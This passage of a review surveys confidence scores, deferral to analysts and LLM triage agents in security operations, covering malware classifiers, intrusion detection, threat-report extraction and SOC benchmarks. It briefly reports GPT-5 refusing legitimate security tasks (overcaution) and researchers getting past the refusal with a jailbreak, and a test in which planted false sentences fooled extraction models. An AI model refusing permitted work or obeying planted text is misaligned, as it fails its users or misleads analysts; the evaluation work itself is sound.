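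One way to stay within the limit is to set a fixed quota. Herzog and colleagues test malware classifiers that can leave a set number of cases unclassified each month. They set each month's cut-off from the scores of the previous six months. This requires no labels, but it relies on new scores resembling the old ones. When they don't, analysts get too many cases or too few.

A quota also doesn't account for how busy the team is at a given moment. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the penalty for handing over a case depends on how many are already waiting, since one more alert adds little delay on a quiet night but holds up everything behind it on a busy morning. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) points out that attackers can also try to exhaust the analysts' attention. A tool that sends every doubtful alert to a person is therefore least dependable when the load is heaviest.

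People's reliability also changes over a shift. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, criticise most earlier work for treating human reliability as fixed, and decide whether to defer to a person based on how well that person has done recently. That could be difficult in triage, where the team may not learn for weeks whether a closed alert was an attack. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models performance as a curve that rises as people warm up and then falls as their workload builds. Each case the system hands over moves the person further along the curve, which can make a later decision worse. The curve comes from a simulator based on psychological principles, and analysts on a real shift may not follow it.

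## Tests of confidence scores on malware, network traffic and threat reports

Researchers can test a confidence score on recorded cases with known answers by counting how many of the model's errors the score would have sent to an analyst. These tests don't involve analysts, but they are an easy way to find out whether a score is worth showing to them. The better ones train the model on older cases and test it on newer ones, because a model in use always judges cases newer than those it learned from.

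### Android malware over 30 months

Transcendent, the conformal malware detector mentioned earlier, dates from 2022. It withholds the verdict on an app when very few past examples of the predicted class fit that class as badly as the app does. Its developers used labelled data to choose the cut-offs that gave the best F1 on the accepted apps while withholding fewer than 15% of them. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are high:

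F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Herzog and colleagues used an evaluation framework called AURORA to compare four configurations of Transcendent with ten other classifiers. They tested them on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about one in ten of them malware. Two of the ten classifiers had two alternative confidence scores each, so the comparison covered sixteen scores.

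Each classifier started with 67,953 labelled apps from 2021. Every month from January 2022 to December 2024, it classified the new apps, received the correct labels for its 400 least confident predictions, and retrained. The first six months were used only to set cut-offs, so the results cover the remaining 30. Herzog and colleagues repeated the test with 50, 100 and 200 labels a month. A fixed number of labels is realistic because review capacity doesn't grow with the number of apps. *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps a day arrive at Google's app store and that an average company can manually review about 80 samples a day.

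DRMD is also the name of the paper's classifier, one of the ten in AURORA. It learns by trial and error whether to call an app harmless, call it malware or hand it to a person. In training, the penalty for handing over an app it would have judged correctly is far larger than the reward for handing over one it would have got wrong.

DRMD had the highest F1 at every budget, but it never had the best ranking. Herzog and colleagues measure ranking by the area between a tool's risk–coverage curve and the curve for a perfect ordering of the same verdicts. The smallest gap always belonged to DeepDrebin, a simpler neural network, either alone or combined with Transcendent. These are some of the results with 400 labels a month:

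| Classifier and score | F1 on all apps | Ranking gap (lower is better) | Share of errors among the 400 least certain apps | Change in F1 on accepted apps, in points | Apps withheld (target 11.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | 10.3% |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 9.9% |
| DeepDrebin with Transcendent | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 11.4% |
| HCC, class probability | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 10.2% |
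| HCC, comparison with similar apps | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 16.2% |
| CADE, class probability | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 23.6% |
| CADE, distance from typical apps | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 12.7% |

HCC and CADE each appear twice because they are the two classifiers with alternative scores. Both entries for a classifier have the same verdicts, so any difference between them comes from the score alone.

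### How confident errors escape review

For all sixteen scores, the 400 least certain apps contained less than a third of a month's errors. A random 400 would have contained 11.7% of them, so the best score was about 2.6 times as good as chance and the worst about 1.5 times. If 3,400 apps arrive in a month and the classifier gets 8.1% of them wrong (the median error rate), it makes about 275 errors. An analyst who checks the 400 apps picked by the best score finds about 84 of these errors and misses the other 190 or so, which are in the 3,000 unchecked apps.

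Most of these errors were probably missed malware. If a tenth of the apps were malware, the median error rate of 8.1% and median F1 of about 38% together imply that a typical classifier caught only about a quarter of the malware, and that roughly nine in ten of its errors were malware it called harmless. Calling every app harmless would have given an error rate of only 10%.

Errors made with high confidence escape review. On this data, errors were concentrated among apps that resembled the training examples, presumably because much of the new malware looked like ordinary software. CADE's distance score is based on the opposite assumption, that a classifier is most likely to misjudge apps unlike its training examples. Of the 1% of verdicts that this score rated most certain, 16.8% were wrong, about twice the average rate. For DRMD, the figure was 13.0%. Retraining doesn't readily correct such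 errors either, since the monthly labels go to apps classified with low confidence.

Withholding the uncertain apps lowered F1 on the accepted ones for nine of the sixteen scores, but F1 on accepted apps can fall even when deferral helps. For example, if a set contains 100 malicious apps and a classifier flags 50 apps, of which 35 are malicious, its F1 is 47%. If 20 of its less certain flags are then sent to an analyst, and 12 of those are malicious, the classifier is left with 30 flags, of which 23 are malicious, and the apps it still has to classify include 88 malicious ones. Its F1 drops to 39%. If the analyst judges all 20 correctly, the F1 of the classifier and analyst together is 49%.

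Herzog and colleagues say that F1 on accepted apps does not measure the result after analyst review. It still matters to a team that acts on the accepted verdicts while the others wait. Transcendent did best on this measure, raising it by 6 to 7 points in all four configurations. But all four placed fewer of the errors among the 400 least certain apps than the classifiers they were built on. A team that wants to find mistakes could therefore reasonably choose a different score from a team that wants reliable accepted verdicts.

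### Drift in the ranking and the workload

Every classifier got worse over the 30 months, losing between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. Most of the confidence scores got worse too. One way to track a score is to measure how often it rates a randomly chosen error as less certain than a randomly chosen correct verdict. DeepDrebin's score did so 72% of the time in the first six months and 65% in the last six. With Transcendent added, the figure fell from 71% to about 60%, so Transcendent's conformal method didn't protect the ranking from drift. HCC's comparison score fell from 62% to 48%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

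The number of apps sent for review also moved away from its target of 400 a month, even though Herzog and colleagues reset the cut-off every month. Too few apps went to review with thirteen of the sixteen scores and too many with the other three. For twelve of the thirteen, the shortfall grew over time. In a version of the test with only 50 labels a month but the same target of 400 reviews, using CADE's class probabilities as the score sent an average of 706 apps a month to review. The monthly number ranged from 33, which would have left a team staffed for 400 nearly idle, to 2,216, more than five times that team's capacity.

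The results were better on older collections of apps. On AndroZoo, with 200 labels a month, 60% of the errors were among the 200 apps that HCC's comparison score ranked as least certain. On two others, DeepDrebin had the highest F1 and the best ranking, with or without Transcendent, and withholding uncertain apps consistently raised its F1. Herzog and colleagues regard the 2021–2024 collection as the most realistic of the four because its builders followed current guidance on sampling and dating apps. The choice of data greatly affects how useful a score appears.

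On AndroZoo, with 50 labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its ranking fell from 76% to 46% on the error-versus-correct comparison, which made the review queue worse than a random sample. A team that tracked only F1 would have missed this. To notice it, the team would also have had to check some of the confident verdicts.

All the labels in these tests arrived immediately and were correct. Real teams often wait for labels and sometimes get them wrong, so the same scores might do worse in practice.

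### Network traffic that an attacker can alter

Malware drifts over years, but an attacker can change network traffic during an attack, for example by sending more packets or padding them. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested how such changes affect a conformal guarantee. Li fine-tuned language models to sort connections into five classes, then added a conformal step that gives each connection a set of possible labels, meant to contain the right one at least 95% of the time. If the set has exactly one label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it sends the connection to an analyst.

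Li then altered the features that an attacker controls, such as the number of packets sent, by random amounts. These are the results for Meta's LLaMA3-8B model at the smaller of two sizes of alteration:

| Dataset | Sets with the right label, threshold from unaltered traffic | Sets with the right label, threshold from altered traffic | Right label ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
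| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 95.0% | 32.1% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 96.7% | 14.8% |

A threshold set using unaltered traffic failed on all three datasets because the altered connections were no longer exchangeable with those used to set it. When Li altered the calibration traffic in the same way, the rate returned to about 95%.

On CIC-IDS-2018, however, the sets then held an average of 4.2 of the five possible labels, so at least 80% of the connections must have received more than one label and would go to an analyst. With the larger alteration, the average rose to 4.5 labels and the minimum to about 88%. The guarantee held because the great majority of connections were left undecided. On HIKARI-2021, where the model still ranked the right label first over 90% of the time, nearly all the sets held a single label. Changing the threshold cannot improve a poor ranking. The two datasets differed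 in the same way with two other language models and with XGBoost, a conventional classifier.

The 95% is also an average over all classes. The sets contained the right label for only 60% of attempts to steal credentials on CIC-IDS-2018 and 48% of attempts to exploit a vulnerability on HIKARI-2021. Using a separate threshold for each class raised the worst figures to 94% and 98%, but it also made the sets noticeably larger on HIKARI-2021, which means more work for analysts.

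The repaired guarantee assumes the defender knows how the attacker will alter the traffic and can generate examples of the altered traffic. Li also tested a stronger attacker, who could query the model's scores and keep the most damaging of 20 random alterations. Against this attacker, the share of sets containing the right label on CIC-IDS-2018 fell to about 87% for LLaMA3-8B and to between 76% and 79% for Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba.

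To defend against this attacker, Li removed every feature that the attacker could change and any feature calculated from one. This left five features on RT-IoT2022. None of the 180 attempted attacks changed the model's input, so its output stayed the same. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell from over 99% to between 86% and 92%. That may be a good trade for defenders who fear an adaptive attacker, since the same attack on the full set of features reduced accuracy to 12% or less.

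The exact guarantee assumes that an attacker can't change five particular features. One of them is the duration of the connection, which an attacker could presumably change by keeping it open. Li altered rows in a table of measurements rather than real packets, and each test used only 300 connections for calibration and 300 for evaluation, repeated with three random samples. The results are enough to show that a conformal guarantee can fail badly under attack, but they are weaker evidence that any particular repair would work against a real attacker.

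### A simulation with assumed analysts

Even a reliable score can do harm if analysts misread it. Chowdhury and Tanvir set out to compare three ways of presenting a model's output, using UNSW-NB15, the recorded network traffic that also appeared in the L2DHF test. No analysts took part. Instead, the simulation assigned a fixed rule for escalating alerts to each display:

| What the display shows | Assumed rule for escalation | Missed attacks: logistic regression / random forest | False alarms: logistic regression / random forest |
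|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | Score of at least 50% | 23,693 / 27,400 | 12,959 / 12,034 |
| Uncalibrated confidence | Score of at least 70% | 32,490 / 27,509 | 9,285 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated confidence, uncertainty level and recommendation | Calibrated score of at least 9% | 2,286 / 77 | 20,396 / 18,007 |

With a random forest, a common type of classifier, the third display appears to reduce missed attacks from 27,400 to 77. Chowdhury and Tanvir conclude that how a tool presents its confidence can change the cost of errors by orders of magnitude.

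The simulation can't support that conclusion, because the threshold changes with the display. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% would catch more attacks even if the screen stayed the same. The third condition also calibrates the scores, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from calibration and how much from the lower threshold. The simulation includes no people, so none of the improvement can come from how they react to the display. Chowdhury and Tanvir also score the conditions by counting a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the same ratio that produced the 9% threshold, so the third condition had a large advantage from the start.

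The case against the second display is weak even under the simulation's assumptions. Raising the cut-off to 70% added almost 8,800 missed attacks with logistic regression, but only 109 with the random forest, where it also removed over 4,000 false alarms. With the random forest, the supposedly misleading display therefore had a slightly lower total cost than showing no confidence at all.

The data also make the low threshold look better than it is. With the random forest, the third condition found 27,323 more attacks than the first and raised only 5,973 more false alarms, or more than four extra attacks for each extra false alarm. In a queue where one alert in 10,000 is real, no change of threshold could achieve that ratio. The simulation does illustrate Elkan's rule for unequal costs. Chowdhury and Tanvir describe an experiment with 40 participants that could test the displays themselves,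 but they leave it for future work.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

A language model can output its confidence as text, so a percentage is easy to add to any alert summary. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on tasks that included general knowledge, logic and reading comprehension. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

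The gap between confidence and accuracy depended on how hard the questions were. To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues created a test called LifeEval. It gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached, then asks it to guess the age at death and estimate the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability comes from US government life tables. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but their real chance of being right was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin they were underconfident, with 80.5% confidence and a real chance of 92.0%.

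People's confidence also changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. If this pattern holds for security alerts, a model's self-reported confidence would be most inflated on the difficult alerts that an analyst most needs to see. A single fixed cut-off would then let too many difficult alerts through without review by the analyst, and send the analyst too many easy ones.

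Models that reason at length before answering did much better on LifeEval than the others, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15. Their stated confidence also followed the real probability more closely (a correlation of 0.94, against 0.48). The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be better. LifeEval is also an unusually fair test of confidence because the question contains everything needed to work out the odds, whereas an alert about the payroll clerk's sign-in doesn't show whether the clerk is in Spain.

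The models also tended to round their probabilities. The non-reasoning models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, and the reasoning models in 61%. Rounding to the nearest 5% turns both a 1 in 50 chance of an attack and a 1 in 10,000 chance into zero, so a SOC can't use such coarse scores to close only the alerts below some very low probability.

### Threat reports and strict scoring

Security companies publish reports on attack campaigns, and analysts read them to learn which group was responsible, which software vulnerabilities it used and how it got in. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, asked three language models to extract these details from 350 reports averaging 3,009 words. Earlier studies had reported precision as high as 97%, but mostly on sentences or short paragraphs.

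On the full reports, the models found 87% to 90% of the vulnerabilities, and 67% to 72% of the vulnerabilities they listed were correct. Of the methods of entry they listed, 53% to 68% were correct. Mezzi and colleagues suggest that background material causes these errors. A report on one campaign often mentions other groups and older attacks, and the models confuse these with the attack in question.

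Mezzi and colleagues measured calibration only for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They calculated its confidence by multiplying the probabilities it had assigned to each piece of text in its answer, rather than asking it how sure it was. Without examples or extra training, the calibration error was between 0.13 and 0.28, depending on the type of detail. Fine-tuning on similar reports reduced the error for vulnerabilities from 0.28 to 0.18 but increased it for campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48, so it doesn't reliably improve calibration. They also ran the models ten times on the same reports and call them inconsistent, but the F1 ranges they give for this task are at most 0.02 wide, so the inconsistency is a much smaller problem than the models' errors.

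Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, tested newer models on the same collection. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash are both cheap to run, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was included as a more capable comparison. On the 93 test reports, the two cheap models found between 81% and 98% of what they should have, but their precision was only 6% to 34%. GPT-6.1-Sol's precision on vulnerabilities was no better, at about 6%.

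Those figures are much lower than the ones in Mezzi and colleagues' test, but the two studies score answers differently, so their results are not comparable and don't show that newer models are worse. Qian counts every name or vulnerability that a model extracts as an answer, while the answer key lists only the main ones in each campaign. GLM-5.3-Flash listed an average of 15.1 vulnerabilities per report, and the key never has more than two. Even if the model always found both, its precision could not be much above 13%.

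Qian also classified the wrong answers. By his weighted estimate, 65.6% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability from an older attack. Another 19.9% belonged to the attack but weren't in the answer key. Only 1.2% had no support in the report, so the models rarely invented anything. Two other language models labelled the answers and a third settled disagreements, but no human expert checked the labels. The estimate does fit Mezzi and colleagues' explanation. It also implies that an analyst who only checks that a vulnerability appears somewhere in the report will approve most of the mistakes.

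### Self-reported confidence and agreement across answers

The models in Qian's test usually reported at least 80% confidence in their answers, but only 5% to 32% of the answers counted as correct. The calibration error of this self-reported confidence was between 0.53 and 0.94. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, because a relevant vulnerability missing from the answer key counts as a mistake. But the models were still overconfident when Qian rescored a sample of the answers by whether they belonged to the attack.

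An alternative to self-reported confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. Qian ran each model on the text five more times, with some randomness in its output, and counted how many of the five answers contained each item. For vulnerabilities, this agreement score had a calibration error of 0.16 to 0.21, compared with 0.84 to 0.94 for self-reported confidence.

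Agreement also ranked the answers better than self-reported confidence did in five of six comparisons (two models and three types of item). Self-reported confidence did better only on attacker names from GLM-5.3-Flash. Of the attacker names that DeepSeek-V4-Flash extracted, 32% were correct. Among the 30% with the highest agreement, 50% were correct, while selecting the top 30% by self-reported confidence raised accuracy by only 4 percentage points.

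Counting how often a name appears in the report is even simpler, and it beat both of those scores on attacker names. It raised precision in the top 30% by 34 to 37 points, presumably because a report repeats the name of the group it is about. The same count made the ranking of attack techniques slightly worse, since reports often describe a technique without using its standard name. A team would therefore need to test its scores separately for each kind of item.

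The type of item also determines where a reviewer should start. Qian simulated an analyst who reads the extracted items in order of agreement, highest first, to confirm the correct ones. For vulnerabilities, the top 20% of the list contained 96% of the correct items. For attacker names, 11 of the first 13 items linked a group to the wrong attack, so the names with the highest agreement most need checking.

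### A false sentence in the source

Both kinds of confidence depend on the text the model reads. In 45 test cases, Qian added one false sentence to a report, matching the report's style. When the sentence said the attackers had used a particular vulnerability, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the claim in 95.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them. When it attributed the attack to a different organisation, they accepted the claim in 73.3% and 95.6% of cases respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also linked a fake vulnerability to the attack in 26.7% of cases where the added sentence explicitly said it was unrelated.

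The models reported about as much confidence in the false details as in the true ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported an average confidence of 98% in the fake vulnerability and GLM-5.3-Flash reported 86%. About 89% of the repeated answers included the fake vulnerability. Qian did not run this test on GPT-6.1-Sol, a more capable model that might be harder to fool.

Whether the models were wrong to accept the sentence is debatable, because their task was to extract the report's claims and they had no other source. But an analyst who sees "98% sure" next to a vulnerability will probably take it as a statement about the attack. Five readings of one report all share its errors, so their agreement isn't evidence that the report is true. Having the model check its own answer didn't solve the problem, and neither did using a separate model. To catch a planted claim, a reviewer would need evidence from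 another source, such as logs from the machine the attackers supposedly broke into.

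## Tests of AI agents that decide alerts without a person

A triage agent can look for that other source itself. It is a language-model system that searches for evidence about an alert, then recommends or decides whether to close or escalate it. When an agent closes alerts on its own, nobody checks the evidence afterwards, so its searches matter as much as its judgement.

### How a triage agent works

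The software around the model gives it the alert and a list of searches it can run. The model picks a search and fills in the details, and the software runs it against the logs and returns the results. This repeats until the model decides it has enough evidence for a verdict or reaches a limit on searches. For the payroll clerk's sign-in, an agent might request a month of sign-ins to the account, then other activity from the Madrid address, then any newly registered authenticator apps. Some systems split this work between several agents. In *CORTEX* (2025), one agent chooses what to investigate, others collect evidence and another gives the verdict.

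An agent both chooses and judges its data, whereas an ordinary classifier scores data its designers chose. The agent can therefore judge what it has read sensibly and still be wrong because it examined the wrong data.

### Five methods on 1,247 alerts

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of agent with ALERT-BENCH, a benchmark they built from public logs of a staged attack on a test network. They replayed four days of logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, and sampled 1,247 of the alerts it raised. The attack caused 225 of the sampled alerts, and harmless activity caused the other 1,022. The agent started each investigation with only the alert and had to search Wazuh for everything else. It could look up other alerts by rule, machine and time, search for a username or address, count alerts, and look for spikes or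 rare combinations.

They compared five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The counts below follow from their published rates:

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in light of the last result | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
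| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

The simplest method did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed far more attacks.

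These rates are calculated per alert, and all 225 attack alerts came from one campaign. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 of them, so an analyst would have had 67 chances to notice the attack. One of the attacks at the supercomputing centre raised a single alert, and an agent that closed that alert would have missed the attack.

### Empty searches as false reassurance

ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

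A search that finds nothing is evidence of safety only if a real attack would probably have left something for it to find. If an agent looks for failed sign-ins to the clerk's account before the Madrid session and finds none, it has learned very little, because a thief with the right password wouldn't have failed to sign in. A search for the wrong username or the wrong hour also comes back empty.

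Treating a lack of records as a sign of safety usually gives the right answer, which makes the habit hard to spot. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct closures and 211 missed attacks. In a real queue, where attacks are much rarer, nearly all such closures would be correct.

Empty searches may not cause all of those 211 misses, since an attack that leaves few traces is harder to recognise anyway. Tsegai and colleagues use the harmless alerts as a control, because empty searches changed their closure rate by at most 2.8 percentage points, but this control is weak because the agents closed nearly all harmless alerts whatever they found. At least one method escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts, which is more telling because it means the evidence for most of them could be found. Still, in 391 of the five methods' 602 misses, the agent had found records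 and closed the alert anyway.

### Self-review and early closure

Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 mistakes and introduced 132, and it lost 54 of the 121 attack alerts it had originally caught. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, yet it missed six more attacks than before the review. It retrieved no new records for 74 of its 95 changes, so it was mostly reinterpreting evidence it had already read.

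The agents also did no more work before closing an alert than before escalating it, although closed alerts, unlike escalated ones, may not get a second look. Four of the five methods retrieved less evidence before closing an alert. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 searches that returned results before a closure and 1.24 before an escalation. This could partly be because there is less evidence to find for harmless alerts, but none of the methods required a fuller investigation before closure.

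### AIDA: investigating, challenging and judging

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these failures. One of its four roles, the Strategist, plans the searches. Another, the Executor, is an ordinary program with no language model that runs them. The Executor adds each result to a permanent record and distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.

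The Adversary then looks for contradictions, unsupported claims and missing evidence. It sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the Strategist's mistakes. The Judge weighs the verdict and the challenge against the evidence, then either decides or sends the case back to the Strategist with a specific request. The process can run for up to three rounds.

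The evidence standard is stricter for closing an alert than for escalating it. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate, and it can close an alert only if it has a positive reason to think the activity is harmless or the investigation is complete enough to justify closure. The Judge is also told that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and that a scan may leave no evidence beyond the alert itself.

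AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. It ran an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. Its searches still came back empty about 1.2 times per alert, but only ten of the 225 attack investigations had an empty search. Four of the seven misses were among those ten, so an empty search still indicated a higher risk of missing an attack.

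In one example, AIDA reviewed an alert about seven logins to a mail account in three minutes from an internal address. The Strategist classified the activity as an attack with 95% confidence. The Adversary objected that there were no failed logins or outside addresses, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert. But a thief who knew the password and was using a colleague's computer might also look the same. All 433 alerts of this type in the sample were harmless, so the test can't show whether AIDA would detect a stolen mail account.

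### Where the improvement came from

The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. The challenge and judgement stages therefore reduced false alarms from 43 to 12 but caught none of the attacks the Strategist had missed. The number of missed attacks had already fallen at the Strategist stage.

A test on 300 of the alerts suggests the same. The Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, but raised five false alarms instead of one. It also processed less than a fifth as much text. Much of AIDA's advantage over the five methods may therefore come from the Strategist's instructions, which deal directly with empty searches and the consequences of missed attacks. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same attack scenario, which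 may also have helped.

The Adversary gives each challenge a strength from 0 to 1. An analyst who reviewed only the strongly challenged alerts would have found none of AIDA's final errors. The strength was at least 0.8 for all 31 overruled verdicts and at most 0.2 for all the others, which included all 19 final errors.

### What this means for 1,000 alerts

About 18% of the benchmark's alerts were attack-related. The right-hand column below applies the same miss rate and false-alarm rate to a queue where one alert in 10,000 is real, as in the earlier base-rate example:

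| Per 1,000 alerts | At the benchmark's rate | At 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 180.4 | 0.1 |
| Sent to analysts | 184.4 | 11.8 |
| Share of those that are real | 94.8% | 0.8% |
| Closed | 815.6 | 988.2 |
| Attack alerts among those closed | 5.6 | 0.003 |

The workload falls sharply, but almost everything that analysts read is now a false alarm. The chance that a closed alert is an attack drops from about 1 in 145 to about 1 in 318,000. If a breach costs $4.88 million, as assumed earlier, leaving a closed alert unread still costs about $15 on average, compared with $10 for reviewing it. Leaving it unread is cheaper if a missed attack costs less than about $3.2 million. AIDA costs about 11 cents an alert.

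A low miss rate is of little use if the false-alarm rate is high. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks, or 2.9%, but escalated 85 of 319 harmless cases. If 1 in 10,000 alerts were a real attack, an agent with those rates would send analysts about 266 of every 1,000 alerts, more than 20 times as many as AIDA. The two agents faced different alerts, so this comparison doesn't measure which is better.

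AIDA's own rates would probably change too. Three rules, covering mail logins, generic network events and encrypted connections, produced 96% of the benchmark's harmless alerts, whereas a real SOC handles a wider mix. The benchmark also counts web scans as attacks to escalate. An agent that escalated every scan at the supercomputing centre, where scans and other failed attempts made up 27% of alerts, would overwhelm the analysts.

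### A two-rule filter does better

Two Wazuh rules for web-server errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts, and neither raised any harmless alerts in the sample. A filter that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed the rest would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, while AIDA missed seven attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms.

The filter shows how little investigation the benchmark requires, although nobody could have chosen those rules without seeing the answers, and web-server errors are often harmless elsewhere. The remaining five attack alerts came from three scans of network services and two uses of sudo, a command that can give a user administrator rights. AIDA caught only one of the five, a sudo alert.

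A fairer comparison would use simple scoring without access to the correct answers. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranks alerts by five features: severity, rarity, whether they recur at regular intervals, how many others appear on the same machine around the same time, and how many different rules those involve. Averaged over eight datasets, this ranking had a 92% chance of placing a random true alert above a random false one, compared with 72% for severity alone. One of the eight was AIT-ADS, the source of ALERT-BENCH's labelling method. The scoring needs no training data or language model. The 92% can't be compared directly with AIDA's results because the scoring ranks alerts without closing them. Tsegai and colleagues could have run it on the same alerts, but they compared AIDA only with the five language-model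 methods.

With its instructions unchanged, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second scenario with more varied attacks, including password cracking and data theft. It raised two false alarms among 317 harmless alerts. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. In the one miss, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs, so the search returned only the alert under investigation. All three reasoning roles accepted this as enough.

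### Older models and newer ones

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the five methods' miss rates are a poor guide to current agents. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions about simulated attacks. GPT-4.1 scored 0.338 out of 1, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606. Models have improved a good deal since then. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) tested models on reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

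Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Qwen3.5 9B, which is small enough to run cheaply, did as well as GPT-4.1 on the 300 alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size, caught only 9% of attack alerts, so AIDA's structure can't make up for a model that is too weak to use it.

Strong models may benefit less from added structure. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) found that explicit instructions to reason before each action helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o considerably but made little difference to GPT-5. The gap between AIDA and simpler methods could therefore shrink or disappear with a current model.

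### What other benchmarks ask for

Jajodia and colleagues' benchmark, SIABench, has two parts. In the first, the agent gets an alert and a recording of the relevant network traffic, and must decide whether the alert is real. In the second, it gets evidence from a known attack and answers a series of questions about what happened. ExCyTIn-Bench also uses questions about known attacks, but the agent has to find the answers in 57 tables of logs. Neither ExCyTIn-Bench nor the second part of SIABench involves a decision to close or escalate an alert.

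*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions on malware logs and threat reports. At the other extreme, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives agents a database of at least 75,000 log records, with no alert or hint, and requires them to report the times of the malicious events.

| Test | What the system receives | Best result |
|---|---|---|
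| SIABench, triage | An alert and the traffic to examine | GPT-5 missed 3 of 55 real attacks and cleared all 80 false alarms |
| SIABench, investigation | Evidence files and questions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully solved 8 of 25 cases |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | A question and searchable logs | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.606 out of 1 |
| CyberSOCEval, malware | A malware log and answer options | About 34% of questions correct |
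| CyberSOCEval, threat reports | Images of a report and answer options | About 53% of questions correct |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Raw logs | Claude Opus 4.6 found 3.8% of malicious events |

Across the tests, agents did best when someone had already picked out the evidence and worst when they had to find everything themselves. The tests used different models and scoring, so comparing them gives only weak evidence, but results within ExCyTIn-Bench fit the same pattern. GPT-4o scored 0.260 with both raw logs and alerts, 0.213 with only the logs, and 0.459 with only the alerts. An agent that scores well on SIABench's triage task therefore may not be able to find the right traffic by itself.

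Some of the low scores are less bad than they look. CyberSOCEval gives credit only if the model selects every correct option and no wrong ones, so random guessing would score below 2%. Its November 2025 results also leave out GPT-5 and Claude 4. Deason and colleagues warn against treating the scores as predictions of performance in a particular SOC.

Models can also refuse security work. GPT-5 treated some SIABench tasks as violations of its usage policy, and Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety rules, to make it finish them. A SOC would need a person to handle the alerts that a model refuses.

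### How far a benchmark can justify automatic closure

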